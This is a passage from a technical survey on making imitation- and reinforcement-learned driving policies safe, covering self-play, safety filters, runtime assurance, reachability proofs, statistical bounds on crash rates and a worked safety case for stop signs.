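A planner's total reward can also rise while it collides more often. When Shang and colleagues trained their planner on the rule-based score alone, its total was 4.7 points higher than with imitation alone, but its collision score fell from 97.6 to 95.3. At-fault collisions therefore occurred in at least 4.7% of scenes, compared with at most 4.8% under imitation. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the planner driving aggressively without human examples to restrain it. The planner did not learn by trial and error, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but a planner trained that way on the same reward could have the same problem.

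### Learning without human driving

A policy trained without human demonstrations cannot copy human drivers' faults. It can instead learn by self-play, in which many copies of the policy drive among each other in a simulator and all learn from the rewards. Apple's Gigaflow, from 2025, trains driving policies this way.

Practising among copies of itself also exposes the policy to many dangerous situations that are rare in recordings, because copies that are still learning cut in front of each other, brake late and block junctions. The policy learns what happens after its own mistakes, which addresses covariate shift. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the planner that had practised among copies of itself collided at much lower speeds than the one cloned from human driving.

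This kind of training takes a lot of computation when it uses images, because the simulator must render every camera's view at every step of a very large number of drives. *DriveZero* (2026) avoids this problem by training in two stages. A reinforcement-learning agent first learns to drive, and then a camera-only planner learns from the agent's drives instead of human ones. Because the planner imitates the agent, it can inherit the agent's faults and may face the usual problems of learning from a privileged demonstrator.

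The main objection to self-play is that the car trains with copies of itself rather than with people. Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one. The copies may settle on the rule that the car going uphill waits, or on the opposite rule, and either rule keeps them from colliding with each other. A human driver who follows the other rule may enter the gap at the same moment as the car. Testing with more copies would not reveal the problem, because they all follow the same rule.

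Developers can vary the simulated drivers so that the policy learns to wait and see what the other car does. They can also write common conventions into the reward, but only the ones they know about. Human recordings already contain these conventions, including ones that nobody has written down. However, training on the recordings also brings back rolling stops and short following distances, unless the reward penalizes each of those habits strongly enough to outweigh the examples.

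## Safety filters that check each action while driving

The methods described so far change what the policy learns. A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged, but checks each action before it reaches the steering and brakes and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The check does not depend on why the policy chose the action, so it can stop a swerve copied from a bad driver as well as one caused by a copying error.

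A filter enforces only the limits written into it. If those limits cover only collisions with detected road users, the car can still roll through a stop sign at an empty junction. To prevent this, developers have to add a rule for stop signs, for example by making the filter treat the stop line as a wall until the car has stopped.

### Finding the smallest safe change

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, describe a filter that allows an action only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. At each time step, the filter takes the policy's proposed action p and searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that minimizes

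‖u₀ − p‖²

under four conditions:

- The predicted path starts from the car's current state and follows a model of its motion.
- Every action is within the limits of the steering, motor and brakes.
- Every predicted state is on the track.
- The last predicted state lies in a terminal safe set, where a simple known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely.

The car executes only u₀, then the filter solves the problem again from the new state. If a safe path can begin with the proposed action p, the filter leaves it unchanged (u₀ = p).

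Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the filter checks every half second, and the terminal safe set contains the states in which the car has stopped before the obstacle. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. In half a second the car would cover 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. That would leave 34.75 metres, but stopping from 21 metres per second takes 21²/(2 × 6) = 36.75 metres, so the filter rejects the action. Coasting at 20 metres per second would leave 35 metres, and stopping from that speed takes 33.3 metres, so the filter would allow it.

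Instead of making the car coast, the filter would let it accelerate at up to about 0.92 metres per second squared, because this is the smallest change that leaves just enough distance to stop. The car would then have to brake fully from the next step onwards. A filter that interferes as little as possible therefore tends to act late and hard. Tearle and colleagues reduce this effect by adding a small penalty for abrupt changes in the controls.

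If the car starts with a safe plan and the motion model is exact, the terminal safe set ensures that the car will have a safe plan at every later step. At each step, the car can keep the rest of its current plan and add one action from the simple controller at the end.

### Protecting DAgger on a miniature track

Tearle and colleagues tested their filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second, so each plan covered three quarters of a second. The terminal safe set contained states close to steady driving along the centre line. To check this set, they ran 1,000 searches for a state in it from which the simple controller would leave the set, and found none.

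The guarantee still has gaps. The check assumed a bend of constant curvature, so the set is not strictly safe where one bend meets the next. The researchers also let the solver exceed the track limits, with a large penalty, so that it would always return an answer.

In the first test, a person with a joystick deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track. The researchers then used the filter to protect the car during DAgger, which normally lets a partly trained policy drive. The demonstrator was a racing controller that plans ahead. Its longer calculations could run after each drive because DAgger needs labels only for retraining.

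In the first round, the policy tried to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later, the car followed a consistent line close to the demonstrator's, with almost no large interventions. Tearle and colleagues show this on track maps but do not count the interventions. The demonstrator was sound, so the filter was correcting the learner's own errors rather than errors copied from the demonstrations.

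### Full-size cars at the limit of grip

In recent tests with full-size cars, most of the planning is done during training. A plain barrier-function filter searches the actions that satisfy the barrier condition at the current moment for the one closest to the proposed action. This is quick to compute, but the filter may react too late to a bend if the barrier function ignores speed, as MEGA-DAgger's does.

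Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained a network to estimate, for each state, how close the car would come to the edge over the next few seconds under the best possible driving. The filter uses this estimate as its barrier function, and each check takes about 3 milliseconds.

In the test, a human driver tried to race a full-size electric car around an oval track with a 12-metre bend radius. The filter reduced the motor torque before the bends, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second, and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians near the track's edges. The car stayed on the track. In one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the unfiltered commands the car ran off the outer edge.

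The network only approximates the safe set, and how accurately it does so depends on the states used to train it. In simulation, a small network with little training had a failure rate of 66% when the researchers uniformly sampled states near the edge. Choosing states along paths that barely stay on the track cut the rate to 30%. Longer training lowered it to about 8%, which is still far from a guarantee of safety.

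In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a network that also receives the shape of the track ahead and the assumed grip of the tyres, so it can work on tracks it has not seen in training. At each step, the filter checks 129 actions and, from those that satisfy the barrier condition, picks the one closest to the proposed action. If none does, a recovery policy trained alongside the network takes over.

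A professional driver was told to drive the car out of a marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and near the edge it usually steered in the direction opposite to the driver's. The car stayed in the corridor in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 metres per second and accelerations of around 1 g.

This comes close to a test with an unsafe demonstrator, because the filter had to overrule input that was persistently wrong. The result was similar in simulation, where a deliberately poor racing controller left the corridor in every trial without the filter and in none with it, on 11 tracks the network had not seen. The filter changed about 74% of the controller's actions, so it was doing much of the driving.

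The filter kept only the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor, so part of the body could cross the edge. The physical tests used two track shapes and no other cars.

### Wrong grip and wrong distances

A filter predicts the car's motion with a model, so it can make wrong decisions if the model is wrong. Sahin and colleagues measured this in simulation by giving the filter the wrong coefficient of friction, which determines how much force the tyres can produce. The true value was 0.92. Errors of about 0.10 caused no violations, but the car left the corridor in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, the car left the corridor in about 90% of trials.

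Assuming too little grip is also dangerous. The filter then intervenes more often, and its corrections can take the car out of the corridor because they suit a more slippery road than the real one. Overestimating grip is worse when the surface is slippery. With a true grip value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for assuming 0.52. The physical car stayed in the corridor with assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, but it drove only on dry pavement, and the researchers did not try the larger errors that caused failures in simulation.

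In the braking example, small errors can cause a collision. If the brakes deliver only 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, the car that coasted has 35 metres left but needs 40 to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Similarly, if the sensors place the obstacle 2 metres too far away, accelerating appears to leave exactly the 36.75 metres needed to stop, so the filter allows it.

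If the sensors miss an obstacle, the filter will allow actions that would hit it. A filter that uses the same camera and detection network as the policy will miss the obstacle whenever the policy does, so it offers no protection against that error. Separate sensors would help, provided they do not fail in the same conditions.

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan try to allow for such errors in *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023). They put a barrier filter around a camera-based policy that had learned to race by DAgger. A second network estimates the car's position and heading from the camera image. The system runs this network several times with random parts switched off, and requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability given the spread of the estimates. An unfamiliar image tends to produce scattered estimates and therefore a larger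 safety margin. This does not help if the estimates cluster around a wrong position.

### Allowing for other drivers

Other vehicles make the problem harder than track edges do, because the filter has to predict what they will do. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a filter into a policy that imitates motorway drivers. At each moment, the system does the following:

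1. The policy proposes a forward and sideways acceleration.
2. The system divides all possible accelerations into a grid of boxes.
3. For each box, it checks whether the car could still brake or swerve to safety afterwards, wherever the other vehicles might go within fixed limits on their speed and acceleration.
4. If the proposed action lies in an unsafe box, the system moves it to the nearest safe one. If no box is safe, the car follows the escape manoeuvre stored at the previous step.

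Checking one action per box can be enough because the safety margin changes at a limited rate as the action changes. If the margin at the centre of a box is 0.6 metres and shrinks by at most 2 metres per unit of change in the action, every action within 0.3 units of the centre is also safe.

On recorded motorway traffic, the filtered policies had a combined collision and road-departure rate of 0%, to the nearest per cent. The rate was 11% to 22% for similar policies without the filter, even though some of them had trained with a penalty for collisions. The filtered policies strayed slightly further from the human drivers' paths. The test was fairly favourable, since the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, and Geiger and Straehle excluded unsafe starting positions and ignored vehicles behind the car.

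Guarding against everything that other drivers could physically do can leave a car with no permitted way to move. Geiger and Straehle suggest responsibility-sensitive safety as a less cautious check. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this framework in 2017, and it assumes that other road users stay within stated limits. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

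d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here v is the follower's speed, w is the leader's speed, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. While reacting, the follower may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking expected of the leader. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's.

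In the earlier example, two cars are 15 metres apart and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1 second, a = 2 and both braking rates equal to 6, the minimum distance is about 41 metres. The rule forbids this half-second following gap, although a screen based on time to collision would pass it. A filter with such a rule could stop close following that the policy had copied from thousands of uneventful recordings.

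The minimum distance depends heavily on the chosen limits. If the leader may brake at 8 m/s² and the follower can count on only 4 m/s², it rises to about 103 metres, which would be hard to keep in dense traffic. A gap of 41 metres is also not enough if the leader hits something and stops instantly, because the follower would then need about 116 metres.

Racing leaves less room for such margins. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters over 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races each:

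| What the filter's training rewards | Safe races | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding danger only | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Avoiding danger and reaching a target | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Avoiding danger, reaching the target and staying there | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The filter that only avoided danger could leave the car stuck behind a slower opponent. With the best filter, the car was about as safe and much faster, so an overcautious filter can slow the car without making it safer. About one race in 50 was still unsafe.

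### Switching to another driver

Instead of adjusting the action, a system can hand control to a backup controller. Tearle and colleagues trace this idea to a 1998 design that switched from experimental control software to a reliable controller when the software failed. This approach works only if the system switches early enough.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common switching rule can fail. The rule simulates the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switches to a backup controller only if it predicts a violation. Suppose the simulation covers one second and the untrusted controller keeps driving at 20 metres per second. The rule predicts a collision only when the obstacle is within 20 metres, but the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. The backup controller brakes fully, and the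 car still hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second.

The filter has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the car safe. This rule can be too cautious if the backup is less capable than the policy. For instance, a backup that only brakes would take over in situations where the policy could have steered round the obstacle.

SafeDAgger, described in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), trains a second network to predict when the policy would disagree with its demonstrator. If the predicted difference in steering exceeds 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, the demonstrator takes over. During training, the demonstrator labels only the situations that trigger a takeover, which greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

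The tests used the racing simulator TORCS, with a rule-based program as the demonstrator. When the switch could hand control to the demonstrator, even a policy trained only by behaviour cloning completed all its test laps. The demonstrator drove for 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy completed the laps without help.

Disagreement with the demonstrator is a poor sign of danger when the demonstrator is at fault. In the earlier example, the demonstrator steers 0.1 and heads into a wall that steering 0.4 would have cleared. A policy that copies the 0.1 matches the demonstrator and keeps control. A policy that steers 0.4 differs by more than the threshold, so SafeDAgger hands control to the demonstrator, who steers into the wall. SafeDAgger can therefore protect against copying errors, but it may also bring back a demonstrator's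 mistake that the policy had avoided.

### Training on data from filtered driving

A safety filter can put the car in situations that the policy has not learned to handle. For example, the filter might move a car onto the hard shoulder to avoid a collision. If the recordings used for training contain no driving there, the policy will not have learned how to return to the lane.

Geiger and Straehle analysed this problem for a demonstrator who always drives safely. If the policy trains with the filter in place, the limit on how much worse it performs than the demonstrator grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If developers add the filter only after training, the shortfall can grow with the square of the length, as in the bound for behaviour cloning. They argue that the gap between the two approaches would be even larger with an unsafe demonstrator. In their motorway experiment, however,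 both approaches imitated human drivers almost equally well, so the worst case may be uncommon on short drives.

A policy that always trained with a safety filter may have little experience of the states the filter kept it out of, which is a problem if the filter is later removed. Developers may remove it if they used it only to protect the car during training. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), for example, ends a training run when a race car's heading strays too far from the planned line, and loosens this limit after each successful lap.

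It also matters whether the training data records the policy's proposed action or the filter's correction. If the policy steers towards a wall and the filter prevents the crash, recording the proposed action with the safe outcome makes that action look harmless. In reinforcement learning, the policy would escape the collision penalty and could learn to rely on the filter. Recording the filter's action teaches the policy a sound recovery, but perhaps a late and abrupt one. Tearle and colleagues avoided both problems by having the demonstrator label the states the car reached, although this works only if the demonstrator is sound. Penalizing each intervention could also discourage reliance on the filter.

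### Filters learned from the same demonstrations

Because barrier functions are hard to design by hand, researchers have tried to learn them from recorded driving. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, assume, as their title indicates, that all the demonstrations are safe. Their method draws a small ball around every recorded state and treats the union of these balls as the region of permitted states. It labels a thin layer around this region as unsafe. It then searches for a smooth function h that meets three conditions:

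- h is positive at recorded states, except those close to the edge of the region.
- h is negative at sampled points in the surrounding layer.
- The demonstrator's recorded actions satisfy the barrier condition, with a margin for errors in the motion model and the sensors.

The unsafe layer consists of states just outside the range of the recordings, not states where anyone crashed. Suppose drivers pass cyclists with gaps of 0.8 to 1.2 metres, the balls have a radius of 0.1 metres, and the layer is 0.3 metres thick. Gaps from 0.7 to 1.3 metres then count as permitted, and gaps from 1.3 to 1.6 metres count as unsafe. If a policy gave a cyclist 1.5 metres, the filter could push the car closer to the cyclist.

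Two checks limit the damage from unsafe demonstrations. Someone has to define a basic safe region, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and the method excludes recorded states that would extend the permitted region beyond it. The barrier condition can also expose a bad recording. If a driver heads straight into a wall, the recorded actions cannot keep the barrier function h from falling below zero, so the search should fail or the learned safe set should exclude the approach to the wall. The proof of safety requires dense enough recordings and correct bounds on the model's errors.

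Close following could pass all these checks. If the car in front never braked hard in the recordings, and developers used those recordings to set the limits on its behaviour, a half-second gap would appear safe. The policy would learn to follow at that distance, and the filter would approve it. A distance rule would avoid this problem if its braking limits were chosen independently of the recordings.

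## Proofs and statistical bounds on collisions

A safety filter checks one action at a time while the car drives. Before releasing a policy, developers also want to know whether it can crash and how often. A mathematical proof can rule out crashes in a model of the car and its surroundings, and a test can put an upper limit on the crash rate under the test conditions. Like a filter, both cover faults copied from the demonstrations as well as the learner's own errors. Much of the research on proofs uses networks trained by reinforcement learning, but the same methods work on networks trained by imitation.

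### Every state the car could reach

Reachability analysis begins with all the states the car might start in and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state it could be in next. If none of these sets touches a wall, the modeled car cannot hit a wall. When a neural network steers the car, the exact sets are too complicated to compute, so a program uses simpler, larger sets that contain them.

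One way to describe the larger set is with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For example, a car's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading θ. For headings within 0.2 radians of straight ahead, sin θ equals θ plus an error between −0.0014 and 0.0014. The program carries such intervals through the equations of motion and the network, and they tend to widen at each step. The computed sets contain every state the car can reach, so if they stay clear of the walls, this proves that the car will not hit them. If a set touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, since the car may be unable to reach the states in the overlap.

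Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied this method to an F1TENTH car taking a right-angled corner between two corridors. A network steered the car using laser distance measurements, and a constant throttle gave it a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The researchers tried to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. To limit how much the intervals widened, the program split the strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. Checking each piece took between one and about three hours on average.

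The program completed the proof for seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 laser beams. With 41 beams, it did not finish two of the 100 pieces for the smaller of two networks, and with 61 beams it ran out of time. A full scan has 1,081 beams. Each beam can hit different walls depending on the car's exact position, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of beams.

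The researchers then ran the twelve controllers on a physical car, ten times each, with the corridor's reflective surfaces covered and again with them uncovered. Grouping the runs by the outcome of the proof gives these counts:

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

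When a beam bounced off a reflective surface, the car measured open space where there was a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs. Its proof was still correct, because it covered only a corridor without reflections. With the surfaces covered, the unverified controllers did about as well as the verified ones, so the counts offer little support for Ivanov and colleagues' claim that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in that setting.

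### Measured sensor errors

Developers can measure the errors that reflections cause instead of modelling the reflections. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) records how far a network's estimate of the car's state is from the truth. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a limit for the next run. For example, given one error from each of 99 runs, the error in a new run has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. Reachability analysis then treats every error up to that limit as possible.

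A limit that must hold throughout a run needs more data. The simplest method divides the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among the steps, which requires at least 1,399 recorded runs for 70 steps and often gives limits too wide to be useful. Geng and colleagues instead set separate limits for different states, so large errors at angles where beams reflect do not widen the limits elsewhere. On a one-tenth-scale race car with laser sensing, their reachable sets were much smaller than those of an earlier method whose limits varied with time.

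The guarantee assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all the runs would not change their joint probability. Runs recorded in a corridor with its glass covered would not support a guarantee for the same corridor with the glass uncovered.

### Proofs for a drive of any length

A proof that covers seven seconds of driving does not rule out a collision after that. To prove safety for a drive of any length, researchers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted action. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves one for a car sharing a single motorway lane with another. When the car is behind, the condition resembles the minimum following distance in responsibility-sensitive safety. A computer checked the proof, which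 allows reaction time and braking force to vary within set limits.

The researchers then searched for states in which a neural network would choose an action that breaks the condition. One small network had driven behind a hard-braking car from 1,000 random starting positions without crashing. In 1.9 hours, the search found 11,059 regions containing states where it would choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car. The search covered every state in the model, including these regions, which the random starts had evidently missed.

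Such a proof applies to a simulator or a road only if its assumptions hold there. In the simulator's original settings, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting before their proof applied. Even then, 181 simulated cars in ordinary traffic crashed while braking fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

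### Barriers with gaps

A barrier function can also prove safety with no time limit if its value rises whenever the car is on the boundary of the safe set. Certifying this condition on the whole boundary is often impossible for a neural controller at high speed. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (Qin, Weng and Gao, 2022) therefore uses almost-barrier functions, which meet the condition everywhere except on a small share ε of the boundary's area.

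They tested it on policies that follow a track, without obstacles or other cars:

| Simulator | Target speed | Uncertified share of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | 0.95% |
| Model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | 13.6% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 8.86% |

The 0.95% figure measures area, not how often the car goes there, so it does not mean about one crash in 100 runs. A car that stays near the middle of the track would never leave the safe set, but one that reaches the boundary once per lap, always at a gap, could leave it on every lap. The boundary lies in a space whose axes include distance and heading, so measuring heading in degrees instead of radians would change the share without changing the number of crashes. An uncertified point may also be safe, because the program may have failed to prove that it is.

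In the slip model and TORCS, the certified barrier depends only on the car's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The program filled in the other variables, such as speed, from the most similar recorded state. This keeps the calculation manageable, since a grid with 150 cells per variable has 22,500 cells for two variables but about 76 billion for five. However, a car travelling faster than the filled-in speed might cross a certified boundary.

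Qin and colleagues worked out which states could lead to one of the gaps within 50 time steps, so that a monitor could warn a human driver in advance.

More recent methods compute safe sets for more detailed models. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) obtains verified safe sets for a seven-variable F1TENTH model and uses them to filter an imitation policy. In the same test, a learned barrier function produced a "safe" set that overlapped heavily with the states it should have excluded. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a safety network on 20 tracks and evaluates it on three others, then on a physical car. Without the safety filter, the car followed the racing line at maximum speed and had three collisions in its first lap. The results on the three new tracks are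 encouraging, but they do not bound the crash rate on other tracks.

### From training environments to new ones

A probably approximately correct, or PAC, bound can provide a limit for new environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) introduced a version for robots that use depth sensors to avoid obstacles, and Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, extended it to imitation. Their method has three steps:

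1. Behaviour cloning produces a family of policies and a distribution P₀, which gives the probability of using each one.
2. The robot tries these policies in N fresh training environments, and each run receives a cost between 0 and 1.
3. Training shifts the probabilities towards policies with low costs, which gives a new distribution P.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

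average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training has moved the probabilities. If the robot never fails in 1,000 training environments, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01, the limit on the failure rate in new environments is 9.7%. With 10,000 training environments, the limit is 3.2%.

The cost depends on whether the robot succeeded, not on whether it agreed with the demonstrator, so unsafe demonstrations do not invalidate the bound, although they may make a good policy harder to find. The main assumption is that the training and new environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown. A guarantee obtained by training on dry streets would therefore not apply to snowy ones.

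In one test, a simulated robot had to get past a table and a chair in a home. A PAC bound guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that the robot would succeed in at least 74.1% of new environments, and it succeeded in 79.9% of 2,000 test environments. Taking more than 100 steps also counted as failure, so some of the failures may not have been collisions. The test runs alone would have supported a stronger guarantee of about 78% at the same confidence. A PAC bound is therefore most useful when developers need all their environments for training and have none left for testing.

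For a robot arm that pushed boxes, the guaranteed success rate from simulation was 88.8%. The physical arm succeeded with 12, 13 and 14 boxes in three sets of 15, so two sets fell short. Ren and colleagues suspect that errors in the depth images and small differences in how the real arm moved caused the shortfall. It could also be due to chance, since the arm succeeded in 39 of 45 attempts overall, or 87%.

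### Staying close to the demonstrator

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the learner strays from the demonstrator's path. The bound is the sum of two terms, the first of which covers copying errors and shrinks as the number of recordings grows. The second covers random disturbances and errors in the system model, which an additional controller counteracts.

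The result assumes that any two nearby paths converge exponentially when the demonstrator is in control. At a rate of 1 per second, for example, a gap of 0.5 metres shrinks to 0.18 metres after one second. The result also assumes that the developer knows limits on the disturbances and model errors in advance, and that the policies respond smoothly to changes in the state. Ordinary driving can violate the first assumption. For example, two nearby paths move apart if a small difference in position determines whether the driver passes an obstacle on the left or the right.

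Even when the assumptions hold, the limit is relative to the demonstrator, like the earlier error bounds, so it offers no protection if the demonstrator hits a wall. It also applies to the average distance, so individual runs can stray further. Gahlawat and colleagues tested the method on a four-variable numerical example, not a car. Under disturbances, the imitation policy alone became unstable, but with the additional controller it stayed near the demonstrator's path.

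### How much a clean test can show

Test runs can bound a policy's crash rate without a model of the car. If the policy crashes with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a crash give an upper limit of about 3/n on p with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. If the policy crashes in some runs, a confidence interval gives the range of crash rates that fit the result.

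| Test result | Crash rates consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No crashes in 50 laps | At most 5.8% per lap |
| No crashes in 100 runs | At most 3% per run |
| 40 crashes in 200 runs | 15% to 26% per run |
| No crashes in 30,000 runs | At most 1 in 10,000 per run |

The 40 crashes were by the MEGA-DAgger learner, which trained on faulty racing demonstrators. The best demonstrator crashed 51 times in 200 runs, 5.5 percentage points more often than the learner. The interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 14 points, so this count alone does not establish that the learner was safer. The worst demonstrator crashed 79 times, and the interval for its difference from the learner is 11 to 28 points, so the learner was clearly safer than that demonstrator.

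Showing that a violation is rare takes a lot of testing. For example, to show that a car runs fewer than 1 in 10,000 red lights, a developer needs to test it at about 30,000 red lights without a violation. If the car runs one, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

Bounding a policy's death rate takes an impractical number of miles. Roughly 1.1 to 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive 250 to 270 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need at least five years. If the policy's true rate were 20% below the human one, about 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of demonstrating the improvement. After any software update that could affect safety, the earlier miles may no longer count.

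### Laps chosen by early stopping

The limit of 5.8% does not strictly apply to the 50 clean laps in Cao and colleagues' constraint-aware racing experiment. The rule of three assumes independent runs, but every test began from the same state, and each lap started where the last one ended. If the car drives almost the same lap every time, 50 laps may provide little more evidence than one lap would.

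The laps were also selected, because Cao and colleagues stopped training at the policy's second set of 50 clean laps. Suppose a developer tests up to 20 saved policies, each of which crashes in 5% of laps, and stops when a second policy completes 50 clean laps. Each policy has a 7.7% chance of doing so, which gives the developer about a 46% chance of reaching a second success and reporting 50 clean laps for a policy with a 5% crash rate.

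To avoid this, the developer can freeze the policy, decide how many laps to run, and then test it from varied starting positions. Laps used in choosing the policy would not count.

### Searching for crashes

Even a large independent test can miss a fault that a policy copied from its training data if the test scenes come from the same drivers. A policy that copied their close following could complete 10,000 such scenes without a collision. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03% on the collision rate per scene, but only for traffic in which the car in front brakes as gently as it did in the recordings. Scoring the policy by its agreement with the recorded drivers would hide the fault completely.

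Another of Prebet and colleagues' networks drove without crashing in its training simulator, where cars seldom braked hard. The researchers then tested it behind a car making an emergency stop and gave it weaker brakes than it had used in training. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although earlier braking would have prevented every crash.

Testers who know about a habit can look for the conditions that make it dangerous. In the earlier example, a car follows 15 metres behind another at 30 metres per second. A tester can replay the scene with the front car braking a little harder each time. If the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the front car whenever that car brakes to a stop at more than 5 metres per second squared.

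*Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, 2022) automated a similar search for two imitation planners. In each of 1,250 recorded four-second scenes, a program replaced the nearest cars with simulated drivers, each either aggressive or cautious. It tried every combination (32 for five cars) and kept the one that scored worst for collisions and close distances.

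Each planner collided once when the other cars replayed their recordings, and eight times in the worst combinations. Almost all the collisions were from behind, because the planners responded too passively to an approaching car. In one scene, the replay had produced only a near miss, which the test did not flag. Du retrained one planner to speed up slightly in this situation, and its collisions fell from eight to five, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of scenes with aggressive driving rose from 60 to 111.

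The program chose the worst traffic in each of the 1,250 searched scenes, so the eight collisions don't give a crash rate for the road. To estimate that rate, testers have to weight the crash rate in each situation by how often the situation occurs. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in 1 in 10,000 periods of following. In testing, the policy crashes in 50 of 500 periods with hard braking and in none of 500 periods without it. The estimated rate is 0.0001 × 10%, or 1 crash in 100,000 periods. Random testing would need about 5 million periods to produce 50 crashes.

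This estimate accounts for the known danger much better than for unknown ones. The 500 periods without a crash only bound the crash rate in ordinary following at 0.6%, 600 times the estimate. The weight of 1 in 10,000 can also be wrong. If developers take it from the recordings that trained the policy, and hard braking is ten times rarer in them than on the road, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low.

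## Safety cases, standards and law for learned driving

Screened data, a safety filter and a clean test each cover only part of the risk, so none of them alone justifies putting a car on the road. A safety case combines them into one evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) gives much the same definition, and the newest international rules for automated driving also depend on a safety case.

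### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in one town. Its policy learned from recordings of human drivers, who came to a full stop in only one of 200 approaches to a stop sign, as in the earlier illustration. The hazard is that a shuttle copies those drivers and enters a junction without stopping. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

| Part of the case | What the company states | Evidence |
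|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle fails to stop on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches to a stop sign | The rows below |
| Data requirement | Every training example of such an approach contains a full stop | A written rule: speed below 0.1 m/s within 2 metres of the line |
| Screening | The training data meet the requirement | A program cut 1 million approaches to 5,000; reviewers watched 3,000 of these and found no rolling stop |
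| Run-time check | If the policy tries to roll through, the shuttle still stops | The filter treats the stop line as a wall; it stopped a test policy built to roll through |
| Test | Policy and filter together meet the claim | No violation in 30,000 varied approaches |
| Monitoring | The company will notice if the claim stops being true | The shuttle logs its lowest speed before each stop line |

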